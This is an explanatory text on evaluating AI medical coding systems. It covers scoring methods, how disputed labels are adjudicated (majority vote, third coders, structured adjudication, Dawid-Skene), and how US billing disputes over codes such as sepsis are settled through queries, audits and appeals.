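Researchers can ask experts to judge an output instead of comparing it with a fixed answer. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2023) did both in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, using lists of diagnoses from 100 outpatient letters at an English rheumatology department. Two rheumatologists and a commercial program coded each line in SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary.

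A panel agreed on the best codes for 102 of the diagnoses that both doctors had coded, and rated each answer as good, acceptable or not acceptable. The two doctors gave exactly the same codes 73% of the time.

| | Exact match with the panel's codes | Good or acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 78% | 98% | 2% |
| Software | 62% | 88% | 12% |

The software and the doctors both look better on the ratings, but exact matching understates the difference between them. The software missed the panel's exact codes 1.7 times as often as the doctors did, but its answers were unacceptable about six times as often. Many of the doctors' mismatches were harmless, while more of the software's were serious. In a note about a blocked heart artery, for example, the software read "RAD" as reactive airway disease.

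The ratings may favour the doctors, because both sat on the panel that judged their codes. The software's maker, though, funded the initial work and had an employee among the authors. The researchers also left out 27 descriptions that were too vague or didn't name a diagnosis, which removed some of the cases most likely to cause disagreement.

Whether a code is acceptable also depends on its use. Del-Pinto and colleagues point out that a general arthritis code may be good enough for a study of all arthritis patients but useless for finding those with one subtype. An expert judging a billing code would need to know the payer's rules as well.

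Expert review works less well for finding omissions. A reviewer can easily see what is missing from the coding of a single line. For a week-long hospital stay, the reviewer has to read the whole chart to find missing codes, and may not do so if the AI coder's list looks reasonable. Developers also need a new review whenever a new version of the model gives different codes, whereas they can reuse a fixed answer key without one.

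### Giving partial credit for near codes

Giving credit for codes that are close to the reference code in the classification is an easier way to avoid treating every mismatch as equally bad. Gan and colleagues recommend such measures for systems that suggest a broad category and leave the details to a human coder.

Partial credit raises the scores only modestly. On MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 records, PLM-ICD's Jaccard similarity was 42% for full codes, 45% when only the first four characters had to match, and 51% when only the first three did. Most of the mismatch therefore came from codes in different categories or codes that either the model or the human coder had left out.

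Del-Pinto and colleagues tested whether answers closer to the panel's codes were more acceptable, measuring distance as the number of steps between two codes in the SNOMED CT hierarchy. The panel rated every exact match as good, and better answers tended to be closer. But 31% of the answers rated acceptable rather than good were more than three steps from the panel's codes, while 60% of the few unacceptable ones were within three steps. One doctor coded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", which was one step away, and the panel rejected it as too broad.

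The similarity between two codes is an even worse guide to their effect on payment. For the hypothetical pneumonia patient, a score based on the first three characters would accept I50.9 in place of I50.31, even though confusing them changes the payment by almost $5,000. It would mark confusing J13 with J18.9 as an error, even though the payment stays the same.

### Using several coders' answers

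If several experts have coded each record independently, researchers can test whether the model agrees with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other. They leave out one expert at a time, score that expert against the rest, and then score the model against those same remaining experts.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this method for skin conditions, and its dataset shows why researchers should keep each expert's answers separate. Three dermatologists reviewed 716 of the public cases, and all three considered the photographs usable in 318. The researchers then had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnoses, which left 78 cases. These were harder than the excluded cases, with more possible conditions and less confident dermatologists.

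Separate answers also let researchers report scores by how much the experts agreed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-rays in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They scored three radiologists and several AI models against the majority view of five other radiologists.

The three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 for spotting medical devices in the X-rays when the five labelers all agreed, more than 22 points above Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. When the labelers split three to two, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of 0.76. The radiologists' advantage disappeared because the labels were too uncertain to show it, not because the models were better at the difficult images. Averaging over all the images would have hidden much of that advantage.

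Researchers could report one score for medical codes that all the coders chose independently and another for codes that only some chose. A model that misses many of the unanimous codes has a clearer problem than one that misses disputed ones.

Even unanimous codes can be wrong if the coders share a mistake. Two answer keys can also differ for technical reasons. Li and colleagues found that the overlap between MDACE's codes and the hospital's fell from 37% to 15% when they looked only at the 50 most common codes, and they attribute some of the inconsistency to the conversion from ICD-10 to ICD-9.

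### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that merging several experts' answers into one label favours models that happen to match that label over models that estimate the uncertainty realistically. It recommends measures that accept probabilities as labels.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) develops such a method for photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists had listed the conditions they suspected in each case, roughly in order. Earlier researchers had merged the lists and used only the top condition as the label. Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 plausible ways to weigh the dermatologists' opinions, which could produce different top conditions. A classifier makes three guesses for each case, and its score is the share of the 1,000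 weightings whose top condition is among them.

In one difficult case, six dermatologists mostly suspected either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier's guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and it scored 0.70. Another classifier's guesses included both, and it scored 1.00. If haemangioma had been the only label, both would have received full marks, even though the first missed a possible cancer.

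At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty of this kind. A classifier's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible labels the researchers used, so a two-point lead over another classifier might mean little. A stricter test, which also covered the second and third most likely conditions, changed the ranking of the four classifiers.

The method depends on how far the researchers trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues couldn't determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. The choice of statistical model also matters, since the classifier that missed melanoma scored 0.52 instead of 0.70 with a different model.

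A simple version for coding would treat a code as two-thirds correct if two of three coders had chosen it. This would reduce the penalty for leaving out an optional code, but also give one-third credit for a code that one coder had added by mistake. The method can't be used on MIMIC's billing labels alone, because each stay has only one list of codes. It also assumes that the experts' opinions are independent, so if payment had influenced all three coders to choose I50.31, the code would be scored as certain.

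| Scoring method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with one set of labels | How well a model reproduces one source's codes | Rewards copied errors and habits |
| Expert review | How many of the model's codes an expert accepts | Can miss omissions, and depends on the reviewer and the use |
| Partial credit | How close the codes are in the classification | Close codes can differ in meaning or payment |
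| Several sets of labels | Whether a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other | Misses errors that the experts share |
| Uncertainty-adjusted score | Expected performance over the plausible answers | Needs several independent opinions and an assumption about their reliability |

### Which figures to report

Gan and colleagues advise against testing AI coders only on the 50 most common codes, partly because the results may not carry over to the full set. In one earlier study, a simple neural network scored higher than a newer system called CAML on those 50 codes but lower on the full set.

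AUC-ROC, a popular measure, is the chance that a model ranks a record that has a given code above one that doesn't. When a code is rare, AUC-ROC can be high even if most of the top-ranked records don't have the code. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records have a code, and the model ranks 190 records without it first, followed by all 10 that have it. AUC-ROC is 98%, but only 5% of the top 200 records have the code. PLM-ICD had an AUC-ROC above 95% on MIMIC, while its average precision, which takes such false alarms into account, was below 70%. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting a precision-based measure as well.

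They also advise reporting the figures that hospitals use for human coders. These include Jaccard similarity and the exact match rate, which is the share of cases in which the whole list of codes is correct. In one British study of 50 cases, human coders had an exact match rate of 54%. None of six older AI coders exceeded 1.1% on MIMIC.

The exact match rate is useful for deciding whether a hospital can skip human review, because a single wrong code means someone has to reopen the case. But it is the measure most affected by disputed labels. If a model has a 95% chance of matching each of 15 codes, independently of the others, it will match the whole list only 46% of the time. On long MIMIC lists, some of which include codes with no evidence in the available notes, even an excellent coder would rarely get an exact match.

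Finally, Gan and colleagues want researchers to score the order of the codes, which most studies ignore. In MIMIC, however, payment may have influenced the order as well as the codes. A fair score would also have to accept either order where the official rules allow both.

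## How do researchers settle disputed codes?

Most benchmarks need one list of codes for each record, so when coders disagree, someone has to decide which codes to keep. Adjudication is a set procedure for making that decision. The table lists four such procedures, roughly in order of how much extra work each takes per dispute.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they see | What record of the dispute survives |
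|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All the coders, with equal votes | Only the patient's record | Each coder's codes, if the researchers keep them |
| Third coder | One more coder, often a senior one | The patient's record, and sometimes the first two answers | All three answers, and sometimes the reasons |
| Discussion to consensus | The whole group | Each other's answers and arguments | Often only the final code |
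| Structured adjudication | Each coder in turn, until they agree or the rounds run out | Earlier answers and written reasons, without names | Every answer and reason, and the cases nobody could settle |

### Majority vote

In *A Shared Task Involving Multi-label Classification of Clinical Free Text*, Pestian, Brew and colleagues (2007) used majority vote to make the answer key for a contest in coding radiology reports. The reports covered chest X-rays and kidney procedures for outpatients at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The hospital's coding staff and two outside coding companies each coded the reports in ICD-9, and a code went into the key if at least two of the three had assigned it.

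Voting on each code separately can produce a list that nobody proposed. In an example from Pestian and colleagues, the hospital gives codes B and C, one company gives A, B and D, and the other gives C, D and E. The majority list is B, C and D. With real codes, such a list could include two codes that the rules don't allow together, or omit a code that another one requires.

The researchers removed the 126 reports, out of 2,216, in which no code received two votes. This made the contest easier because the coders agreed least on those reports. The researchers also ignored which code each coder had listed first, although the order affects billing.

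| Compared with the majority codes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Company Y | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Company Z | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The best software in the contest had a micro-F1 of 0.89, about the same as the human coders' scores. Neither side's scores measure skill alone, because each human coder had helped choose the answers and the software had trained on 978 reports with the majority codes.

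The hospital's low macro-F1 comes from rare codes, where the two companies often agreed on a code that the hospital had left out. The hospital may have missed these codes or followed a local rule. Pestian and colleagues say hospitals and insurers often add their own rules to the official ones. A vote can't show which happened, because nobody has to give a reason.

Researchers still settle disputed codes by majority vote. For the 500 test records in *RuCCoD*, a Russian dataset, a code counted as correct if two of three experts had chosen it.

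### A third coder

Researchers can avoid the work of producing three full sets of codes by having two people code everything and calling in a third only when they differ. India's Million Death Study does this on a very large scale, as Aleksandrowicz, Malhotra and colleagues (2014) explain in *Performance criteria for verbal autopsy-based systems to estimate national causes of death*. Most people in India die at home without a medical certificate, so surveyors interview the family. Two physicians, chosen at random from a pool of 300, then read the report and independently assign an ICD-10 code for the cause of death.

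The physicians had coded about 200,000 deaths in this way by 2014, and initially agreed about two-thirds of the time. When they disagree, each sees the other's code and key words, but not the other's name, and can keep or change their own code. If they still disagree, a senior physician reads the codes and key words from both rounds and decides.

The third person can also work without seeing the earlier answers. In *Causes and trends of under-five mortality*, a study of child deaths in Ethiopia, the third physician coded the case independently. If the third code matched neither of the first two, the researchers recorded the cause as undetermined. This keeps the third opinion separate but leaves some cases without a code. A senior physician who has read both arguments can settle more cases, but may be swayed by a confident argument for the wrong code.

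*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) is a good model for reporting the results. Two experts judged 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 326 items (65.2%), and a third person settled disputes on another 143. The researchers excluded the remaining 31 because both experts, or the third person, had declined to answer.

The researchers also classified the 143 settled disputes. In 39.2% of them, the two answers were interchangeable, and in another 36.4% the difference had no clinical importance. Only 8.4% were clinically significant. A coding benchmark that reported its disputes this way would show how many affected payment and how many were over an optional code.

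Some researchers leave disputes unsettled. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the CPT codes for visits of different complexity. An expert recoded 117 visits and agreed with the professional coder's final billing code on 52 (44%). The researchers put the other 65 in a separate "Disagreement" set. They had no record of the professional coder's reasoning, so they couldn't check it.

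Keeping disputed cases in a separate set is better than dropping them. *Computer assisted verbal autopsy*, a study from Sierra Leone, tested language models only on deaths where two physicians had initially agreed on the broad cause. Those labels are more trustworthy, but the models' scores don't apply to the harder cases the physicians disputed.

### Discussion to consensus

Discussion works better than voting when one person has noticed something the others missed. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods using photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 images for damage caused by diabetes, then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed.

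Before the discussion, the majority grade identified 88.1% of the cases that the group eventually judged moderate or worse, while individual specialists identified between 74.4% and 82.1%. These figures are measured against the group's final grades, which could include mistakes the specialists talked each other into. But many of the disputes were about visible details. When Krause and colleagues compared the final grades with a majority vote by three general ophthalmologists, the most common cause of error was that the ophthalmologists had overlooked a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

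Coders can miss notes in long charts. If one of three coders finds a physician's note about acute kidney injury and the other two miss it, a majority vote removes a correct code. In a discussion, the coder who found the note can show it to the others.

The retina specialists also found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, so they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. A group of coders could do the same with a vague rule. Their codes would become more consistent, but they would partly reflect that group's coding style, since another group might interpret the rule differently.

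Discussion among experts takes too much time for a large training set. Krause and colleagues used it only for the test images and for 3,737 images used to choose the model's settings. They kept grades made without discussion for the 1.6 million training images. Developers of AI coders could similarly reserve discussion for the records they use to test a model and choose its settings.

### Structured adjudication with written reasons

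In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues began with ordinary discussions among three sleep technologists. The group sometimes favoured its most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Moving to a video call didn't solve this, so the researchers built an online system that hid the experts' names.

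The test involved 36 experts in 12 groups of three. Each group classified every 30-second segment of one patient's overnight recording as one of five sleep stages. The experts first worked alone. Then each took a turn reviewing every disputed segment, with the others' latest answers and reasons on the screen. They had to support each decision with at least one rule from a list of 36 and indicate how far the recording met that rule's conditions, and they could add a comment.

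The experts disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 segments (44%). After three rounds, 1,667 of those disputes (37%) remained, so full agreement rose from 56% of all segments to 84%.

The written reasons helped explain why some disputes remained unresolved. The best predictor of an unresolved dispute was disagreement over whether a feature, such as slow brain waves, was present. Groups whose members had different levels of experience also left more disputes unresolved. From the final answers alone, the researchers could have counted the unresolved disputes but not identified which rules or features caused them.

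A similar form for coding could ask whether a physician had diagnosed the condition and whether it had led to treatment, tests or monitoring. A coder who wanted to add low sodium for the invented pneumonia patient would have to answer no to both questions. But Schaekermann and colleagues expect their method to work better for tasks with a few categories than for those with a very large number of possible answers or several answers per record, and medical coding has both of these difficulties.

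Each expert in the sleep study earned $112.50 for about three hours' work. The payments totaled roughly $4,050, or about 40 cents per 30-second segment of sleep, but a hospital chart takes far longer to review.

The record of a dispute can also help with training. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists received feedback on difficult images. Those who also saw the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their own mistakes.

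### Estimating each coder's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless coder as much influence as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method instead estimates how often each coder makes each type of mistake, and uses those rates to estimate the right answer. Dawid and Skene designed it for patient records where nobody knows the true answer (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979).

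Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with numbers that would suit a coding decision. Suppose the heart failure code belongs on 20% of records, and three coders have these habits:

| Coder | Adds the code when it belongs | Adds the code when it doesn't | Decision on this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Add |
| B | 65% | 30% | Add |
| C | 90% | 20% | Leave out |

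The method compares how likely these three decisions are in each case:

code belongs: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

code doesn't belong: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

probability that the code belongs = 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11

There is an 89% chance that the code is wrong, even though the majority would add it. A and B often add the code by mistake, so their votes are weak evidence for it. C rarely misses the code when it applies, so C's decision to leave it out counts for more.

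In practice, the method has to estimate the coders' error rates too. It can start by treating the majority answers as correct and counting each coder's errors against them. It then uses these error rates to calculate new probabilities for every record, and those probabilities to recalculate the error rates. The record above has a 0.89 probability of no heart failure, so it would add 0.89 to coder A's count of false additions. The method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

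Estimating how often each coder misses a condition requires many records that several people have coded. If a condition appears in 2% of 500 records, there are only about ten cases to estimate from. Most ICD-10-CM codes are much rarer.

The method also assumes that each question has one true answer. Suppose two coders always add the code for an unvaccinated patient and a third never does. The method will probably count the third coder's omissions as mistakes, even though the code is optional.

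### When coders make the same mistakes

Combining coders helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three coders each make the wrong yes-or-no decision 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If three coders each get 30% of records wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 21.6%. With 11 such coders, it would fall to about 8%. But if all the coders make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 30% of records however many of them vote. If they share half of their mistakes, so that all of them are wrong together on 15% of records, extra votes can't bring the error rate below 15%.

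A shared payment incentive can lead coders to agree on a doubtful code. For example, three coders who have all learned to look for major complications may add the same doubtful heart failure code. They may keep this habit when hired for a research project, even though no bill depends on their work. Even in the 2007 contest, all three sources coded professionally, and Pestian and colleagues note that the codes on a radiology report serve to justify the procedure.

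Dawid-Skene doesn't solve this problem because, in its usual form, it assumes that coders' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. If coders all add the same false code, they agree perfectly, and the method rates them as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that difficult items can cause shared mistakes even among people with no common bias. For example, every coder could easily miss a diagnosis on page 200 of a chart.

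Researchers can reduce the risk of shared errors by choosing coders with different employers and training, including some who have never worked under the same payment rules. They also need to check a sample of unanimous codes, because adjudication normally examines only disputes.

### Why agreement after discussion doesn't measure reliability

Reliability means that other coders, following the same instructions, would produce much the same codes. Researchers can measure it only if the coders work independently, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) explain in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Discussion removes the disagreements that the researchers are trying to measure, as it did when MDACE's coders reviewed their work together.

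Coders can reach perfect agreement simply because the junior one defers to the senior one. Suppose a senior and a junior coder choose the same principal diagnosis in 60 of 100 records. They discuss the other 40, and the junior coder accepts the senior coder's choice every time. Their agreement is now 100%, but if the junior coder has learned nothing, they will agree on only about 60 of the next 100 records.

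Seeing an earlier answer can have a similar effect, even without discussion. If the junior coder sees the senior's codes first and accepts half of those she would otherwise have changed, they will agree on 80 records instead of 60. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* mentions both vocal leaders and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already has in mind) as dangers in expert panels.

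Hiding names helps reduce the influence of seniority, but it doesn't stop experts from being swayed by earlier answers. In Schaekermann and colleagues' system, experts could see how many votes each answer had. During early tests, some changed their classifications without reading the discussion, so the researchers made the discussion open automatically. Some of the later rise in agreement could still have come from experts going along with the majority.

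The same caution applies to *An improved method for physician-certified verbal autopsy reduces the rate of discrepancy*, a study from Burkina Faso that added a panel of physicians to settle disputes over causes of death. Such a panel should reduce disagreement whether or not its answers are more accurate.

Discussion can make coders more consistent, but researchers need new records to test whether it has. *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page from Virginia Tech, advises setting aside a fresh set for people to code separately before any discussion.

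Researchers can also test a procedure by giving the same records to several groups. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five groups of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One group met in person and four used an online system. Kappa between the in-person group and each of the others ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the procedure is reliable, because the groups reached their answers separately. But their version of kappa gives partial credit for nearby grades, so the figures would probably be lower for a task that required an exact match among thousands of codes.

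### Judging the reasons for a code

The procedures above are usually meant to produce one answer, so they can remove valid differences along with mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues developed VariErr, a method in which people judge the reasons for labels instead of agreeing on one label.

Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to give a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

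In one example, the first sentence says a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says it can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and both stood by that answer. Another chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reason. "Contradiction" therefore counted as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted it.

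By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. Each pair still had an average of 1.5 labels, so many of the differences remained. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the answers that annotators had rejected in their own work, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only the answers that most of the other annotators accepted. These increases come from removing answers, so they don't mean that the annotators would agree more on new sentences.

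Chew and colleagues used VariErr as a case study for their model of labelling errors, partly because the same annotators returned to the same items.

Researchers would need to adapt the method in several ways for medical coding. Each coder would have to cite the passage that supports a code and the rule that calls for it. Existing datasets with marked evidence, such as MDACE, include the passage but not the coder's reasoning about the rule.

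Coders would also need to explain omissions. After the first round, the researchers could list every code anyone had proposed and ask those who left one out why they did. "The rules make it optional" would support treating the difference as valid, while "I didn't see that note" would reveal a mistake. The audit by Shing and colleagues collected reasons for rejecting codes but not for leaving them out.

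VariErr's definition of an error is also too lenient for coding. A coder who misunderstands a rule may defend the same wrong code a month later. Independent judges would have to check the coders' reasons against the official rules, using the same documents the coders used. They would also need to review each complete list of codes, because two codes can each have a good reason and still be incompatible.

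This method would take a lot of time. VariErr's annotators each spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or 20 minutes of work for every pair of sentences. If four coders each gave 15 codes for a hospital stay, with a reason for each code, and all four judged every reason, one stay would require 240 judgments. A hundred stays would require 24,000, about three times as many as the whole VariErr dataset contains. Researchers could reduce the work by asking for reasons only on disputed codes and a random sample of the unanimous ones, which they would include to catch shared mistakes.

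## Who settles disputed codes when payment depends on them?

On a real bill, unlike in a research study, payment depends on how a disputed code is settled. The hospital and the insurer usually want different answers, and each controls part of the procedure for settling the dispute. In the United States, a dispute over a hospital code can pass through four stages.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | Who gains |
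|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The treating physician, at the request of hospital staff | The chart and the physician's knowledge of the patient | The hospital, if the answer adds a better-paid code |
| Coding | The hospital's coder | The physician's words, the official guidelines and published advice | The hospital, in the same way |
| Payer's review | Coders and clinicians working for the insurer or its contractor | The records the hospital sends | The payer, if the reviewer removes a code |
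| Appeal | The payer at first, and sometimes an independent reviewer or judge later | The same records, with arguments from both sides | Whoever wins, though a judge has no stake |

### Asking the physician

Suppose the invented pneumonia patient arrived with a temperature of 38.6°C, a pulse of 104, a breathing rate of 24 a minute and a white-cell count of 13,500. The coder wonders whether she had sepsis, but the physician wrote only "pneumonia", and a coder can't make a diagnosis from vital signs and lab results.

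Under CDC guidelines, coders can generally accept a diagnosis only from the patient's provider, the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for it. Ten exceptions cover supporting details, such as body mass index, which can be coded from a dietitian's note, though the provider still has to diagnose the obesity. An AI coder therefore needs to know who wrote each note as well as what it contains.

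The coder can query the physician. For sepsis, the guidelines require a query if the physician writes "urosepsis", a vague term that has no code of its own. The coder should also ask if the physician diagnoses sepsis but the blood cultures are negative, or if it isn't clear whether sepsis caused an organ to fail.

A query can easily turn into a request for the answer that pays more. To prevent this, AHIMA and ACDIS, the professional associations for health-information staff and documentation specialists, publish joint rules. The 2022 version says a query must present the relevant findings from the chart and must not mention payment. A multiple-choice query should offer only diagnoses that the findings support, plus options such as "other" and "unable to determine". Staff may not use a yes-or-no question to introduce a diagnosis that nobody has documented.

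For this patient, an acceptable query would list her vital signs, white-cell count and antibiotics, then ask the physician which condition they reflect. The choices could be pneumonia without sepsis, sepsis due to pneumonia, another condition, or unable to determine. A query that listed the same findings but asked the physician to document sepsis would be leading.

These rules control how staff word queries better than they control which queries staff send. Suppose staff find 20 charts where the physician may have left out a major complication and 20 where a documented complication looks doubtful. If they send queries only about the first 20, the hospital's codes would shift towards higher payment even if every query were neutral. AHIMA and ACDIS also expect queries about doubtful diagnoses, but the hospital can lose money by sending them. The physician's fee doesn't depend on the DRG, although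 many physicians work for the hospital that receives the payment.

### Who writes the rules

CMS, NCHS, AHIMA and the American Hospital Association approve the official guidelines. When the guidelines leave a question open, a coder can send it to the hospital association, which publishes answers in a quarterly newsletter called *Coding Clinic*. CMS pays hospitals and the association represents them, so neither side writes the rules alone, but private insurers are not among the organisations that approve them.

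The advice can change. The first issue of 2026 clarified advice on two surgical devices and corrected advice on coding a heart attack and a clot in a graft, according to AAPC's *ICD-10 Coding Clinic (Q1 2026)* (2026). A code that was correct when the hospital sent the bill may be wrong under later advice, so anyone who keeps it as a reference label should also record its date.

### Coding validation and clinical validation

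If the physician answers the query with "sepsis due to pneumonia", that settles the code, because CDC guidelines base code assignment on "the provider's diagnostic statement that the condition exists". Even for HIV, they require only the provider's statement, not a positive test in the record.

The patient had both conditions on arrival, so the coder lists sepsis first and pneumonia second. That moves her stay from DRG 193 to DRG 871, which covers sepsis with a major complication and no more than 96 hours on a ventilator. DRG 871 has had a weight of roughly 1.9 in recent years, compared with 1.3144 for DRG 193. The physician's answer would add about $4,000 to the payment.

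The insurer can check the sepsis code in two ways. In coding validation, a reviewer checks whether the code matches what the physician wrote and follows the coding rules. In clinical validation, a reviewer checks whether the patient met the criteria for the disease. Medicare's instructions to its recovery auditors, the contractors who look for overpayments, treat clinical validation as a separate job that requires a clinician.

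A sepsis code can pass the first check and fail the second, partly because doctors and insurers use two definitions of sepsis. The older one requires an infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an abnormal white-cell count. The newer one, Sepsis-3, published in 2016, requires an infection that has impaired organ function. Doctors measure the impairment with the SOFA scale, which gives up to four points for each of six organ systems, and look for a rise of at least two points.

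The invented patient had all four signs. If her blood oxygen was slightly low and her other organ systems were normal, she would have one SOFA point.

| Check | Result for the sepsis code |
|---|---|
| Coding validation | Passes, because the physician documented sepsis |
| Clinical validation, older definition | Passes, with four signs when two are enough |
| Clinical validation, Sepsis-3 | Fails, with one point when two are necessary |

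Nobody has misread the chart, yet an insurer that uses Sepsis-3 would remove the code and pay for pneumonia.

The code set also fits poorly with the newer definition, Sepsis-3, under which all sepsis involves organ dysfunction. CDC guidelines allow a code for sepsis alone and require an extra code for severe sepsis when the physician documents organ dysfunction linked to it. An insurer that applied Sepsis-3 strictly could question almost any bill that had the sepsis code without the severe sepsis code.

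*Coding Clinic* advised in late 2016 that the code stays the same whichever definition the physician used. It said that a hospital or insurer might require particular criteria, but that this was a clinical matter outside the coding system. The advice answers the coder's question but does not resolve the payment dispute.

Clinicians may disagree even when they use the same categories. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (Rhee et al., 2016) reports a survey in which 94 physicians, most of them critical-care specialists, read five written cases and decided whether each patient had sepsis and how severe it was. Their agreement was poor (kappa 0.29). Five cases chosen for a survey may be harder than the usual mix. Still, when an insurer's doctor rejects a sepsis diagnosis, that may be just another physician's opinion.

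### The insurer's review and the hospital's appeal

A private insurer saves money when its reviewers remove a code. In traditional Medicare, recovery auditors earn a percentage of the money they recover, but they must return the fee if the hospital wins its appeal. That discourages weak challenges only when the hospital is likely to appeal.

Hospitals complain most about the criteria. In a letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (2026) accused private Medicare plans of denying basic benefits under inconsistent and often proprietary criteria that are stricter than Medicare's. Its main example was sepsis, for which it said many plans had stopped covering early treatment. The association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations with money at stake, and the letter includes no figures on how often this happens.

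The same letter asks CMS to curb automated payment cuts and "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a less serious code than the hospital billed. It also recommends that vendors test hospitals' AI coding tools for hallucinations, meaning invented information.

In traditional Medicare, a hospital can appeal through five levels. The contractor that processes Medicare's claims reviews the case again, then a separate contractor does. The hospital can then go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. With private insurance, the hospital usually starts with the insurer's own appeal process, and the contract between them may determine what happens next.

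The American Hospital Association says some private Medicare plans also keep control by treating a refusal to pay for an inpatient stay as a contract dispute, which removes it from Medicare's appeal process. CMS has told plans that refusing to pay for the type or level of care is a coverage decision, which carries appeal rights. The association's example concerns whether a patient needed to be an inpatient at all, but a plan might more easily present a dispute over one diagnosis code as a contractual matter.

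In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department reported that private Medicare plans had reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed in 2014–2016. But they had appealed only about 1% of denials, so the result is weak evidence about the other 99%. It also covers refusals of care and payment in general, not just coding disputes. Hospitals probably appeal cases that they expect to win and that are worth the cost. Many would drop a $4,000 dispute long before a hearing.

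### How Medicare audits private plans

Medicare's risk-adjustment data validation (RADV) audits check the diagnoses that private plans submit to raise their members' risk scores. In these audits, insurers defend the member codes that Medicare pays them for, whereas they challenge hospitals' codes when they have to pay for them.

CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) sets out the current audit method, which covers 2024 payments based on visits in 2023. Auditors check hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), groups of related diagnosis codes that raise the plan's payment.

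CMS starts with members who stayed in the plan throughout 2023 and had at least one HCC, and leaves out some groups, such as people in hospice care. It then uses models to predict whose risk scores would fall most in an audit. Only members that at least one model places in the top quarter can be in the sample. CMS picks 35, 50, 100 or 200 of them at random, with larger samples for plans with more eligible members.

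The plan has to send at least one valid record for each HCC. A valid record comes from a face-to-face visit in 2023, which can be by video, with an acceptable type of provider who signed the record legibly. A laboratory report alone doesn't count. For each member, the plan may send up to twice as many records as there are audited HCCs, so up to six for a member with three.

The plan also labels each record as inpatient or outpatient, and this label determines which coding rules apply. The plan may submit a single progress note from a hospital stay as an outpatient record, but then a diagnosis the note calls "probable" would not count.

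Certified coders then review the records under the official guidelines and *Coding Clinic*. This is coding validation, so a clear diagnosis from the physician can pass even if another doctor would doubt it. One coder reads each valid record. If that coder finds no support for an HCC, a second coder reviews the record, and a third reviews it if the first two disagree.

This procedure protects plans from wrongly losing a code much better than it protects Medicare from wrongly accepting one. Suppose each coder makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, and the third coder's decision is final. A supported code fails only if the first coder rejects it and then either the second does too, or the second accepts it and the third rejects it:

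0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.019

An unsupported code passes if the first coder accepts it, or if the first rejects it and the other two accept it:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.109

The audit would wrongly reject about 2% of supported codes but wrongly accept about 11% of unsupported ones. If the plan sent two records and neither supported the code, the chance that at least one passed would be about 21%.

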